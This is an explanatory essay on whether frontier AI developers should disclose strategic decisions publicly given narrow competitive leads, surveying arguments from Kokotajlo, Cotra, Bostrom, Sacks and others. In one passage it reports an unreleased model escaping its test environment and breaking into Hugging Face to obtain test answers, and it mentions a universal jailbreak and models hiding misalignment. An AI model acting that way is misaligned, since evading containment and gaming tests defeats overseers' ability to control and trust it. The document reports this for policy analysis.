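# Transparency and Competitive Speed in Frontier AI Development Decisions

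## What frontier AI developers decide, and who gets to see it

Frontier AI developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. They include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta in the United States and Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek in China. These companies decide when to train a model, whether to use it in their own research and whether to sell it. They make these decisions mostly out of public view, often with a lead of only weeks or months over a rival. Who should see those decisions, and when, if each week a developer spends deliberating may weaken its position against rivals?

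### Decisions and their audiences

A strategic decision sets a developer's course. Executives and staff usually learn of it first, followed by the board and investors, then any government testers and outside evaluators to whom the company has given access. Rivals and the public tend to learn last, at the same time. Much of what they learn comes from system cards and safety frameworks. A system card is the developer's account of a model's tests, risks and safeguards. A safety framework is its published set of rules on which safeguards a model needs at each level of capability. The table shows the usual pattern, though companies sometimes depart from it.

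| Decision | Who normally knows beforehand | When rivals and the public learn |
|---|---|---|
| Start or delay a training run | Executives and research staff; the board, for the largest commitments | Often only when the model appears; a delay may never come out |
| Use a model internally | Staff; at some companies, evaluators with inside access | At release, months later, or after an incident |
| Release a model | Staff and board; government testers and evaluators with early access | On release day, usually with a system card |
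| Hold a model back | The same people as for a release | Only if the company announces it or someone leaks it |
| Change a safety framework | Executives and board | When the company publishes the new text |
| Take funding or list shares | Board, the investors approached, the securities regulator | At the announcement or the public filing |
| Lobby on a law | Executives, policy staff, the lawmakers they meet | In outline from lobbying reports; in detail only if the company publishes its position |

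Outsiders are most involved in a release decision before it is final, but even then they only advise. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes a case from April 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, took six hours of expert effort to find a universal jailbreak (a way to bypass safeguards across the board) in OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final configuration, and OpenAI released the model anyway. Transformer pointed out that nothing required the company to heed its evaluators.

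A government may also keep what it learns to itself. In *AI #172* (June 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reported that the US government had told its testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to stop publishing evaluations. Disclosure is restricted when a company tells only chosen outsiders, and public when it tells everyone what it decided, on what evidence and for what reasons. A company can disclose the same decision to chosen outsiders first and to the public later. Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had confidentially submitted a draft share registration to the US securities regulator, and the public could read the prospectus only in November.

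Decisions to hold a model back are the hardest to count. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not release Claude Mythos to the public. Nolan (2026), in *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*, called it the first model that the company had publicly judged too risky to release. Outsiders would have had no way to know if Anthropic or another developer had quietly shelved an earlier model.

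### Three practices that share a name

People use the word "transparency" for three practices that reveal different things. One is publishing technical work, either research findings or a model's weights, which are the billions of numbers that training produces. Anyone with enough hardware can run a model whose weights are public. But companies that release weights typically keep the training data, code and methods to themselves, as AI Central's *What "Open-Weight AI" Means* explains. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

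A developer can also publish a system card with facts about a finished model, such as its test scores, known faults and safeguards. Outside testers disclose such facts when they report their results.

Publishing decisions together with their reasons is a separate practice, and it is the one at issue in the dispute over strategic decisions. A company would disclose that it had weighed a release, what evidence it had, who objected and why it went ahead. Outsiders can know a lot about a model without having this information. They knew about GPT-5.5's hacking ability and the existence of the jailbreak, for example, but had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that the repaired safeguards were good enough. Similarly, someone who downloads an open-weight model can inspect every number in it and still not know why its developer thought it safe to publish or what the company plans to train next.

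The other two practices remain useful for comparison because developers have long published research, weights and test results but have rarely published their deliberations.

### How small the leads are

A developer's lead is the time by which its best model is ahead of a rival's. Among the large US companies, that lead is now a matter of weeks, and which company is ahead depends on the ranking used. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released flagship models between November 9 and 18, 2026, according to the release dates in TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent composite of tests, and displaced Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from first place. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* noted that first place had changed hands "again".

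Google instead came first on Arena, a site where users compare models' answers without knowing which model wrote them. It held the top three places in the ranking for the last week of November, and Fable 5.2 came eighth, according to *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家. The best Chinese model was 22nd, but only 39 points behind the top model. On Arena's Elo scale, that gap means voters would prefer the top model's answer about 56 times in 100. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February, ranked one place above Fable 5.2, so the votes probably reflect taste as much as capability.

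The lead over open-weight models is longer and better measured. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag for each major open release by counting the days from when a publicly available proprietary model first matched its score to when its weights became public. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, since the lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model. The best US open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

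Other estimates of the lag are longer. Epoch AI, a research group that merges many benchmarks into one capabilities index, estimated that the best open-weight models had lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. Its *Open-weight models* puts the lag in hacking skills alone at six to seven months as of October.

Estimates of the US lead over China overlap with these, because the strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed US ones by four to 14 months since 2023, and by seven on average. In mid-2026, the UK's AI Security Institute found that leading Chinese open models matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. CAISI, however, placed DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind in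 the spring of 2026 and said the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* cautioned that the agency probably has a political agenda and that an independent index showed a fairly steady gap. DeepSeek itself estimated that V4 was three to six months behind.

Part of this disagreement is due to the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison across 17 benchmarks, found open models four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions are not openly available. Public benchmarks seem to understate the gap. The published comparisons also leave out anything the leading developers have built but not released, a limit that Raschka acknowledges. For both reasons, three or four months is better read as a minimum for the US lead than as a best guess.

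Developers' positions also change. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July 2026 and ninth by September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). The United States may now be gaining ground. Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs) could leave Chinese developers up to nine months behind.

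### What a few months are worth

More than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, an account of the company's prospectus. Anthropic would lose a third of that six-month window by holding back a finished model for two months, if a rival released its next model on schedule regardless. In the same prospectus, the company warned investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to competitors without similar constraints.

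The commercial case for speed has limits. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a research note for investors, estimates that benchmark leads have a half-life of six to 12 months but that customers' switching costs do not fade in the same way. A developer with large firms tied into its products can presumably trail competitors for a while without losing many of those customers.

Governments and executives also give a strategic reason for speed. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, took Kimi K3's success as proof that the United States could not risk slowing development with excessive regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants development to slow down, but he also argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build powerful AI first.

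### How internal use can widen a lead

Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model for its own work before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) describes how every well-known model spends months in this state while the company tests and refines it. The paper also identifies a commercial motive for prolonging this period. Once a model can do the work of software engineers and researchers, selling access to it helps competitors catch up.

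A simplified example shows why a leading developer might keep its newest model to itself. Suppose two developers work at the same pace, one is three months ahead, and the leader's newest model makes research one and a half times as fast. If the leader keeps the model to itself, the follower needs three months to build its equal. In that time the leader does work that would previously have taken four and a half months, so the gap in capability grows by half. If the leader instead sells access on the first day, and the follower uses the model for its own research, both speed up at once. The gap stays at three months of work at the old pace, which the follower can now cover in two months.

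In this example, secrecy alone widens the gap in capability but doesn't lengthen the three-month lead. Once the follower has an equal model, it works faster too, and covers the four and a half months' worth of progress in three months. The lead would lengthen only if something else, such as a shortage of chips, also held the follower back.

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI models help build more capable models, which then help build the next, with less and less human work at each step. Developers are some way into this process, but outsiders cannot easily tell how far. The Decoder reported in the spring that OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese developers have all said their models already speed up their research. PitchBook reports that Claude handles the merging of more than 80 percent of Anthropic's production code and that the company's engineers ship eight times as much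 code per day as in 2021 to 2024, though code volume is a loose proxy for research progress. In July 2026, more than 1,290 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter warning that automated AI research was close and that companies were moving towards it faster than anyone could handle. Amodei's proposals for legislation include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

Outsiders see this stage least clearly. Delaney and Acharya wrote in August 2025 that the dangers of internal models were invisible to the public, policymakers and outside auditors. That has since begun to change. In *AI #197*, thezvi reports that Anthropic has let in embedded evaluators (outside assessors with access close to an employee's) and that OpenAI has allowed some form of the same. But the public learned of the best-known internal episode of 2026 through its consequences. OpenAI had left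 an unreleased model unsupervised for a week during a hacking test, with its safeguards lowered. In *AI #179 Part 1*, thezvi recounts how the model escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the answers to the test.

### Three positions

Supporters of public disclosure want developers to tell everyone what they decided and why, because everyone bears the risk. Others want developers to decide privately and quickly. They argue that explaining decisions takes time and informs rivals, and that a careful company that falls behind loses its influence over how the technology develops. Supporters of restricted disclosure take a middle position. They would let a regulator or an evaluator bound to confidentiality inspect the decisions and the evidence without passing either to competitors.

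## The case for opening these decisions to the public

Supporters of public disclosure give several reasons for it, each of which could be right even if the others are wrong. Some believe people are entitled to know about a risk that a company imposes on them. Others mainly want more people checking for mistakes, or think executives take more care when they know critics will read their reasons. Some also argue that secrecy hides a great deal from citizens but little from rival states.

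### A say for the people at risk

Beth Barnes, who founded the model-evaluation organisation METR, made an argument based on consent in an interview with 80,000 Hours. She expects that the world in general would refuse even a one percent risk of destroying civilisation just to get the benefits of AI sooner. A one percent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths. If developers are taking a risk of that order, they are doing so on behalf of people who never agreed to it.

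*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, contrasts AI with older hazards. People who wear a seat belt greatly reduce their own risk, but nobody can individually "opt out" of what widely deployed AI does to a society. The moral premise is that people who cannot escape a serious risk should have a say in whether someone takes it, and they can have no say in a decision they have never heard of. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and the policy analyst Dean Ball agreed on this despite having disagreed about SB 1047, the California AI bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. They published joint proposals in the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* quotes them as calling deliberative regulation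 "simply impossible" while the public has no idea what companies are building.

Barnes is predicting what people would accept, and the survey results that Bommasani and colleagues cite are less one-sided than that prediction. Of 1,500 Californians surveyed in 2023, 48 percent were worried or pessimistic about generative AI and 38 percent were optimistic or excited. But these feelings are weak evidence of how much risk those people would tolerate.

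A bigger gap in the argument is that citizens can have a say without seeing everything. They have a say in the safety of nuclear plants, for example, through officials who read documents that the public cannot. Kokotajlo doubts that this would work for AGI, which he defines as AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), he predicts that a company close to AGI would brief the White House and hardly anyone else, and that the president, now party to the secret, would see a whistleblower as a traitor. This is a good reason to distrust briefings for a few people in the executive branch, but a weaker reason to distrust an independent regulator that answers to the legislature.

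A commenter on Kokotajlo's post objected that nobody knows how to combine the preferences of all humanity faithfully, so publicity would end in a government takeover or a badly designed vote. Kokotajlo's proposals do not call for a vote, however. The same small group would still decide, but after an argument in which many more people could take part.

### Mistakes that insiders miss

Kokotajlo worries mainly about error. In April 2025 he guessed that companies typically announce a new capability three to nine months after it first appears internally. He expects leaders to lengthen this delay once their models can automate research. During that time, a few dozen people would have to establish whether the models are aligned, meaning that they have the goals and limits their developers intended. A similarly small group of executives and officials would read the reports and decide which worries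 to dismiss. They might have to decide, for example, whether to retrain a model so that people could monitor its thoughts, even though retraining would take a lot of time and money, weaken the model and possibly not work.

He compares this with the physicists who feared that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. They did the calculations, argued and concluded that it was safe. He expects equally grave arguments inside AI companies, but with more speculation, because AI researchers have no equivalent of the laws of physics to calculate from. Some failures would also be unusually hard to spot, because a misaligned model may act to hide the fault. A single such case could be catastrophic if the model is more capable than its overseers.

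He thinks openness would help by bringing 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the problem. As a rough illustration, suppose each reviewer independently has a one percent chance of spotting a particular flaw. Thirty reviewers would find it about 26 percent of the time, and 300 would find it about 95 percent of the time. Colleagues who share an employer, a deadline and a set of assumptions are not independent, so thirty insiders may be worth considerably fewer than thirty independent reviewers. The same applies to outsiders who all read the same blogs.

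The best first-hand evidence comes from Ajeya Cotra of METR, who helped run a months-long review, with only partial access, of the risk that AI companies lose control of their models. In *Total research transparency would be nice*, Cotra (2026) says the questions had to be planned around an argument worked out in advance, since each one needed an obvious link to misalignment. METR could not simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail. A friend of Cotra's compared the questionnaire to auditing a building's security without the blueprints, by asking whether anyone knew of an unlocked door. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and for months only a tiny group at METR could discuss everything the companies had shared. When a wider circle of peers joined in, they raised "a whole host of new considerations and framings". In a separate exercise, one METR employee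 worked inside a company for three weeks without being able to tell his manager how it was going.

Cotra's account is persuasive about how confidentiality narrows a discussion, but Cotra does not report that any of the late considerations overturned a conclusion. METR has an interest in wider access, though the point does not depend on METR's position. In a later essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) warned that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because companies do not yet make standardised claims that anyone could cleanly check. An auditor can confirm that a company followed its rules, but working out what the rules should be takes a wider scientific argument, and the participants need to see the evidence.

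### Reasons that critics will read

The deterrence argument assumes that executives care what people outside the decision will think, and that they will decide more carefully if they expect to have to explain themselves. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, counts the companies' own staff as part of that audience. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, he argues that companies are scared their staff will see them as "the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and hire the people they need. He also sees public anger as a sanction that works faster than legislation.

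Bommasani and colleagues rely more on comparison between companies. If every developer publishes its safety measures and outsiders verify them, a developer with weak measures is easy to identify, and companies have a reason to compete on safety. Careful companies could also lower their risk of being sued. Tobacco is a cautionary example. Cigarette companies paid for campaigns to cast doubt on the harms of smoking even though their own research had confirmed them. Litigation eventually brought the evidence out, and a 1998 settlement required the companies to pay an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over its first 25 years. Bommasani and colleagues explicitly decline to attribute the same motives to AI companies.

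Kokotajlo wants transparency to deter a handful of people with secret control of AGI, who could use it to help them seize power. Even well-meaning leaders might ask it how to avoid trial for their earlier reckless decisions. Cotra adds that open training records would make it much harder for a company to build hidden loyalties into models that governments and armies depend on.

The tobacco case shows that concealment can harm the public, but not that people reason better when they must publish their reasons. They may put less in writing, or prefer the option that is easiest to defend. Published thresholds have a related problem, known as Goodhart's law, which is that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Cotra already finds it hard to tell whether training has just taught models to do well on the alignment tests that companies report. Of the arguments for disclosure,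 deterrence depends most on how much disclosure has changed developers' conduct, which is an empirical question.

### Stalin and Congress

Kokotajlo argues against secrecy as a defence by citing the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. Its leaders worked hard to hide it from Congress, partly for fear of losing their funding. They failed to hide it from the Soviet Union, and Stalin ended up knowing more about it than Congress did. Kokotajlo likewise expects the Chinese government to find out about AGI through spying and hacking, while American citizens are kept unaware. If so, publishing a model's capabilities and the argument for its safety would tell the public a great deal, while giving China little new information and little help in going faster.

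Some evidence supports the premise about spying. Delaney and Acharya report that in 2023 a hacker with no known ties to any government obtained information about how OpenAI's researchers design models from the company's internal communications. A state could presumably do better. The comparison with the Manhattan Project may even understate the problem for citizens, because elected officials commissioned that project, while private companies run today's AI projects.

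The Manhattan Project comparison is weaker when applied to rivals within the US. A US developer also competes with other US developers, which probably do not spy on one another as well as the Soviet Union spied on the project. A commenter under the post made this objection and added that Kokotajlo's measures would leak a lot of useful information, because internal scores and employees' remarks would point competitors towards promising research and help them raise money. Another commenter replied that this explains why no company would disclose alone, but that a rule covering all of them is a separate matter. The reply is fair, but it implies that a company disclosing alone would be at a disadvantage. Kokotajlo answers that rivals will race about as hard as they can regardless, a claim that history from the 1940s cannot settle.

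A third commenter argued that scientists leaked atomic secrets so that no single country could dictate to the rest, which telling Congress would not have achieved. Employees of AI companies may or may not share this motive.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, draws the opposite lesson from the atomic bomb. In the *Lock Down the Labs* section of Situational Awareness, he begins with physicists who wanted to continue fission research but keep the results from the Nazis. Niels Bohr told them that secrecy must never enter physics. Aschenbrenner sides with the physicists who wanted secrecy, and thinks AGI secrets deserve the protection that the United States gives to its bomber and submarine designs. But he and Kokotajlo are partly talking about different secrets. Aschenbrenner wants to protect the knowledge of how to build AGI, while Kokotajlo mostly wants companies to publish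 what their systems can do and why they believe those systems are safe. The comparison supports Kokotajlo on publishing those facts, but it doesn't justify publishing methods.

### How openness could cost no speed

Bommasani and colleagues make a more modest claim, that the AI industry "is not at the Pareto frontier". A company that values both openness and speed is on the Pareto frontier, a term from economics, when it cannot gain more of one without losing some of the other. A company that is not yet on the frontier can become more open without slowing down.

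A hypothetical company needs 12 weeks to prepare a trained model for release. Its safety team writes the board a memo setting out the test results, the objections and the reasons for going ahead. The company has three options.

| What the company does with the memo | What the public can read | Weeks from training to release |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps it internal | Selected test scores | 12 |
| Publishes it on release day, without exploitable details | Scores, objections and reasons | 12 |
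| Publishes it 30 days before release and invites comment | The same, in time to object | About 16 |

Moving from the first option to the second requires some editing, which staff can do while engineers prepare the launch, so the release date doesn't change. Moving from the second to the third gives the public a chance to object, but the company loses a month.

Bommasani and colleagues believe that much of the disclosure they want is like the second option. Companies already produce most of the information for their own use. Publishing what competitors already know gives away little or nothing, and companies can show sensitive commercial material to the government alone. General facts about a risk, especially one that other models have already demonstrated, give attackers little help.

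Their evidence that the industry has this slack is weaker. They point out that AI is an immature technology with immature norms, and cite an index that scored 14 major developers on transparency in 2024. The average was 31 percent for measures to reduce risk and 15 percent for the effects of models in use. These scores show that companies disclose little, but not whether they could disclose more without harming their competitive position. The claim is most plausible for reasons that a company publishes after acting, as in the table, and least plausible for plans that rivals don't know about and could respond to, such as the start of a training run.

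### What computer security learned

Supporters of openness often point to computer security, where experts once faced a similar choice. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, trace the shift toward openness to 1883, when the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain safe even if the enemy steals its design. They acknowledge that hiding a design makes an attacker's work harder. But people who rely on hiding it feel safer than they are, and they lose the help of outsiders who would have found the weak points.

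Companies resisted this for decades, and some attacked the researchers who reported flaws. The two sides gradually worked out coordinated disclosure, in which a researcher reports a flaw to the developer privately, allows time for a repair, and then publishes the flaw so that users know about it and other designers can learn from it. Many companies now pay for such reports. Hall and colleagues see no sign that openness has crippled the industry, and say that its members came to accept slower development as worthwhile. They also cite the security expert Bruce Schneier, who cautions that open code is safer only if people study it and developers fix the flaws they find.

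A false assumption behind a decision to train a model is like a software bug in that it exists whether or not anyone publishes it, and outsiders may notice it first. But a researcher can demonstrate that an attack works, while people may go on disagreeing about whether a training run was reckless. Software flaws can also usually be repaired, and the waiting period before disclosure allows time for that. A company that publishes its reasons for a training run after the run has finished can improve only its next decision. Developers also have less reason to welcome objections to their strategy than bug reports, which improve their product, because the objections mostly delay them.

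Even actual flaws in AI models fit the pattern imperfectly. Hall and colleagues note that a model's faults may be tied to its training data, so it is unclear whom a researcher should tell. They also mention a proposal to compare AI with biosecurity instead, because weaknesses in both fields can be very hard to fix. That comparison would favour more caution about publishing.

The security model fits one part of a strategic decision well, the safety case. This is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Like a cipher's design, it sets out assumptions that critics can attack one by one, and its author should want to learn of any flaw before relying on it. Coordinated disclosure starts with private notice and ends with publication, so it is a precedent for confidential inspection followed by eventual openness.

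### What supporters ask for

Bommasani and colleagues want companies to disclose the motives for their decisions, the evidence behind them, and the resulting costs and benefits. Others focus on unreleased models. Kokotajlo proposes that once a company's models reach a set score on agreed tests, the company should publish its best internal results on every capability of interest. The proposal would also give at least 10,000 outside researchers heavily monitored access to every model the company is still using internally. *Model access for third-parties* (2026) similarly calls for outside safety researchers to have access to the same models as a developer's employees.

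When companies disclose a capability matters as much as what they disclose. Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Transformer that the public deserves to hear about a capability closer to when a company notices it, so that people have longer to prepare. Delaney and Acharya call the interval before release an "adaptation buffer", in which security firms, for instance, could use a new model to find and patch weaknesses before attackers have anything as good. Patel (2026) goes further in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*. Amodei had proposed a waiting period before a company may use a new model to help build a better one, and Patel would require the company to have the model in public use for at least 90 days first. This would close most of the gap between what insiders and outsiders know. It would also prevent a company from developing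 a successor with a model it judged too dangerous to release.

Kokotajlo proposes that companies publish safety cases, keep them up to date and take public comments on them. Employees could criticise the safety cases online without asking permission. Bommasani and colleagues want legal protection for whistleblowers to cover more than reports of lawbreaking, because a company can release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any law.

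Developers have accepted some of this. Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* called for public visibility into safety practices "while preserving private sector agility". Its proposed minimum requirements include a published safety framework, processes for whistleblowers and a system card for each new model. But the card would be due at deployment, later than Wildeford or Kokotajlo would like.

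Most supporters would still keep a lot secret. Kokotajlo's 2025 proposals would keep model weights secure so that terrorists cannot get them. Bommasani and colleagues would withhold personal data, and details of specific vulnerabilities until they can be fixed. Kokotajlo's organisation has since proposed more openness. Its Plan A, published in July 2026, would let anyone see nearly everything an AI researcher can see, including training code and model designs, and run the same experiments. Weights and customer data would stay protected. But the plan assumes a treaty under which the United States and China regulate frontier development together, so neither would need to fear that the other was cutting corners to get ahead. Cotra would welcome the plan, but concedes that it would wipe out enormously valuable intellectual property and give up much of the US lead. She expects to have to settle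 for a more limited system built on outside auditors.

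## The case for deciding quickly and in private

The case for private decisions comes from people who disagree about much else, including OpenAI's founders, an Oxford philosopher, the chief executive of Anthropic and a technology adviser to President Trump. They all worry that publishing a decision can make it worse, or can let someone less careful make the next one.

### From open research to withheld details

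In May 2015 Sam Altman told Elon Musk by email that there was almost certainly no way to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. The two men helped start OpenAI at the end of that year. The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, qualified the idea within weeks. On January 2, 2016, he wrote to Musk, Altman and Greg Brockman about an article on "hard takeoff", a scenario in which AI suddenly becomes vastly more capable. The concern was that if this happened, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. Sutskever thought it would make sense to "start being less open" as OpenAI got closer to building AI. He thought everyone should benefit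 from the result, but that the company did not have to share the science. Musk answered "Yup". OpenAI (2024) published the exchange while Musk was suing it. VentureBeat's *5 revealing details from OpenAI's emails with Elon Musk* quotes more of the email, including Sutskever's remark that sharing everything was still the right strategy for a while "for recruitment purposes".

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that if every developer has the same algorithms and code, only computing power and data separate them, so more of them reach advanced AI at about the same time. If the leader in such a close race takes six months to build and test a way of controlling its system, it may lose its lead to a team that doesn't. Any safeguard that makes a system slower or weaker carries the same risk. A larger field makes this worse because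 it is more likely to include someone reckless. If each rival independently has a 10 percent chance of going ahead without safeguards, the chance that at least one will is 27 percent with three rivals and 65 percent with ten.

People who cite this argument for secrecy tend to leave out its limits. Bostrom was writing mainly about science and source code. He thought openness about safety techniques was "unambiguously good", provided it did not reveal too much else. He also generally welcomed openness about a developer's goals and governance, and wanted outsiders to be able to supervise its plans. He noted that a project could start open and close later, but that a policy its owners can reverse does not firmly promise anyone a share in the benefits. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, asked which aspects of AI research should be open and which closed, and found AI safety researchers divided.

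OpenAI's move away from openness became fully visible in March 2023, when it published its technical report on GPT-4. The company withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method, citing both competition and safety. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2023) treats the report as an open declaration that OpenAI did not intend to be transparent. Sutskever had based the argument in his email on safety. When a company gives both reasons for withholding information, outsiders cannot tell whether it would still withhold it if only one applied.

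### What rivals could copy

A company that cannot profit from its ideas has less reason to pay to find them, an old argument in economics that Bostrom traces to Joseph Schumpeter. Forcing developers to give away their discoveries might therefore slow the whole field. Bostrom also points out that copying takes time, so whoever has an idea first keeps some advantage even after publishing it.

Suppose a developer finds a better training method that a rival would need four months to discover independently and six weeks to put to use. Publishing at once would save the rival the four months, though it would still need the six weeks. If the developer waited four months to publish, the rival would save no time. When the lead between the top US companies is a matter of weeks, saving a rival four months could easily reverse their order.

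This is a strong reason to keep methods secret for a time, but a weaker reason to keep decisions secret, because a rival cannot train a better model by learning why another company's board accepted a risk. Still, explaining a decision can reveal something about methods. A company that explains why it abandoned a line of research saves its rivals the effort of trying it, and a company that explains why it trusts a safeguard may have to describe how the safeguard works.

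Rivals can also copy a model through distillation, which uses the model's answers and does not depend on disclosure. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that Amodei called for tighter controls on distillation in July 2026. Any customer can collect a model's answers, so a developer that sells access is already exposed to distillation and would gain little protection by also hiding its reasons for the release.

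### What attackers and governments could learn

Aschenbrenner's case for secrecy is mostly about the theft of methods and model weights. Stealing weights requires access to a company's building or network, which a thief would not get from reading why the company decided to train the model. But disclosures that reveal which company has something worth stealing, or where its safeguards are weak, might help a thief.

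VandeHei and Allen (2026) describe such a disclosure in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. On November 30, Anthropic announced that unreleased Claude models had found a new attack on the mathematics behind new encryption standards. Experts said the attack needed an impractical amount of computing power, but cryptographers were alarmed enough to set up an emergency group. The announcement gave defenders an early start, but it also revealed to every intelligence agency that Anthropic held an unreleased model with this skill. Anthropic evidently thought the early start was worth the exposure, at least for an attack that is not yet practical.

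Bostrom adds a danger that developers rarely mention in public, which is that openness about capabilities makes nationalisation more likely. A government that can see what a company's models can do knows when and where to step in. Whether that is bad depends on who would otherwise be in charge. The US government did intervene abruptly in June 2026, when it gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos. But Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) reports that officials acted after Amazon, a business partner of Anthropic, came to them with concerns about a jailbreak, so keeping information from the public would not have protected the company.

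### Announcements that make rivals hurry

A developer that announces a breakthrough tells its competitors that it is possible and that they are behind. They may respond by spending more, testing less or releasing early. Even Kokotajlo believed that announcing milestones toward AGI would have this effect, until he came to expect a hard race regardless. Bostrom was undecided. He thought openness about capabilities would help society prepare, but in some models it could make a race worse.

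This argument covers more strategic decisions than the one from copying, because the news alone can make competitors hurry. Plans to start a training run or to use a new model internally are news of this kind. The effect of announcing a pause is less clear. Amodei has disclosed that Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks. A rival could take that as permission to slow down or as six weeks to catch up. The argument is much weaker once competitors have seen a decision carried out. By the day of a release, they already know about the model, so explaining why the company released it gives them little more reason to hurry.

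### Queues and pressure groups

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, thinks public oversight of AI would be inherently slow. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*, quotes his prediction that a regulator would "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval". The DMV, which issues driving licences in many US states, is known among Americans for its waiting times. Sacks says China would not accept the same constraints, so the United States would be handicapping itself.

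Kahn replies that plenty of industries do well under safety rules. San Francisco regulates its restaurants quite heavily and has more than 3,000 of them. China already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI-generated content, and the United States won the Cold War while strictly regulating nuclear material. These examples show that regulation can coexist with competition, but they are weaker evidence about speed in a field where the leader may change within a month. Sacks's argument is stronger on that point, because a 30-day public comment period could use up a developer's entire lead over its nearest rival.

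The queue, however, comes from requiring approval in advance, so a company that publishes its reasons after acting doesn't have to wait. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks himself prefers to discipline AI companies through product liability. In American liability lawsuits, the injured party can usually demand internal documents. His alternative would therefore expose some of the same decisions, but only after someone had been hurt, as happened with the cigarette companies.

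A related fear is that organised groups would take over a public process. Bostrom writes that a technocrat might see the European debate over genetically modified crops as a case where public involvement held back a beneficial technology that scientists and officials would have allowed. He also gives the democratic reply that programmers, executives and government insiders have narrow interests of their own and should not settle such questions alone. The crop debate is a fair warning about holding public votes or hearings before a release, but it is a poor reason to withhold an explanation afterwards, unless one thinks the public should not be able to object even then.

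### Speaking frankly

Committee members talk differently when their minutes will be published. An engineer might not write that a model frightens her if the sentence could appear in a newspaper, and a director might not admit to changing his mind. As a result, the people deciding have less information, and the published record makes the discussion look tidier than it was.

The argument that confidentiality protects frank advice is well established in law. In *United States v. Nixon* (1974), the US Supreme Court accepted that a president's advisers might hold back if they expected their words to become public. But it treated frankness as one interest among several, and ordered Nixon to hand over the tapes for a judge to review in private, which limited what would become public.

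OpenAI's founders expected their early emails to stay private, so Sutskever could tell his colleagues that openness was partly a way to hire people, which he would hardly have said in a press release. Privacy made him more candid with his co-founders, who needed to know the policy's purpose. But the researchers OpenAI was recruiting, and the public that took the company's name at face value, had good reason to want to know it too. The emails' eventual publication also shows that privacy is never certain. Executives at every large developer must now expect that a court may one day publish their messages, so some of the candour that transparency might discourage has presumably been lost already.

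Of the arguments for privacy, only the need for frankness applies more to reasons than to technical secrets. It supports keeping deliberations private, including drafts, doubts and who said what, more than it supports withholding a company's final statement of its reasons. Courts publish reasoned judgments while judges keep their discussions confidential, and a developer could likewise publish the evidence and the main objections without attaching names. A company with only a handful of safety staff would find that harder, because colleagues could often guess who had objected.

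### Costs that only large companies can carry

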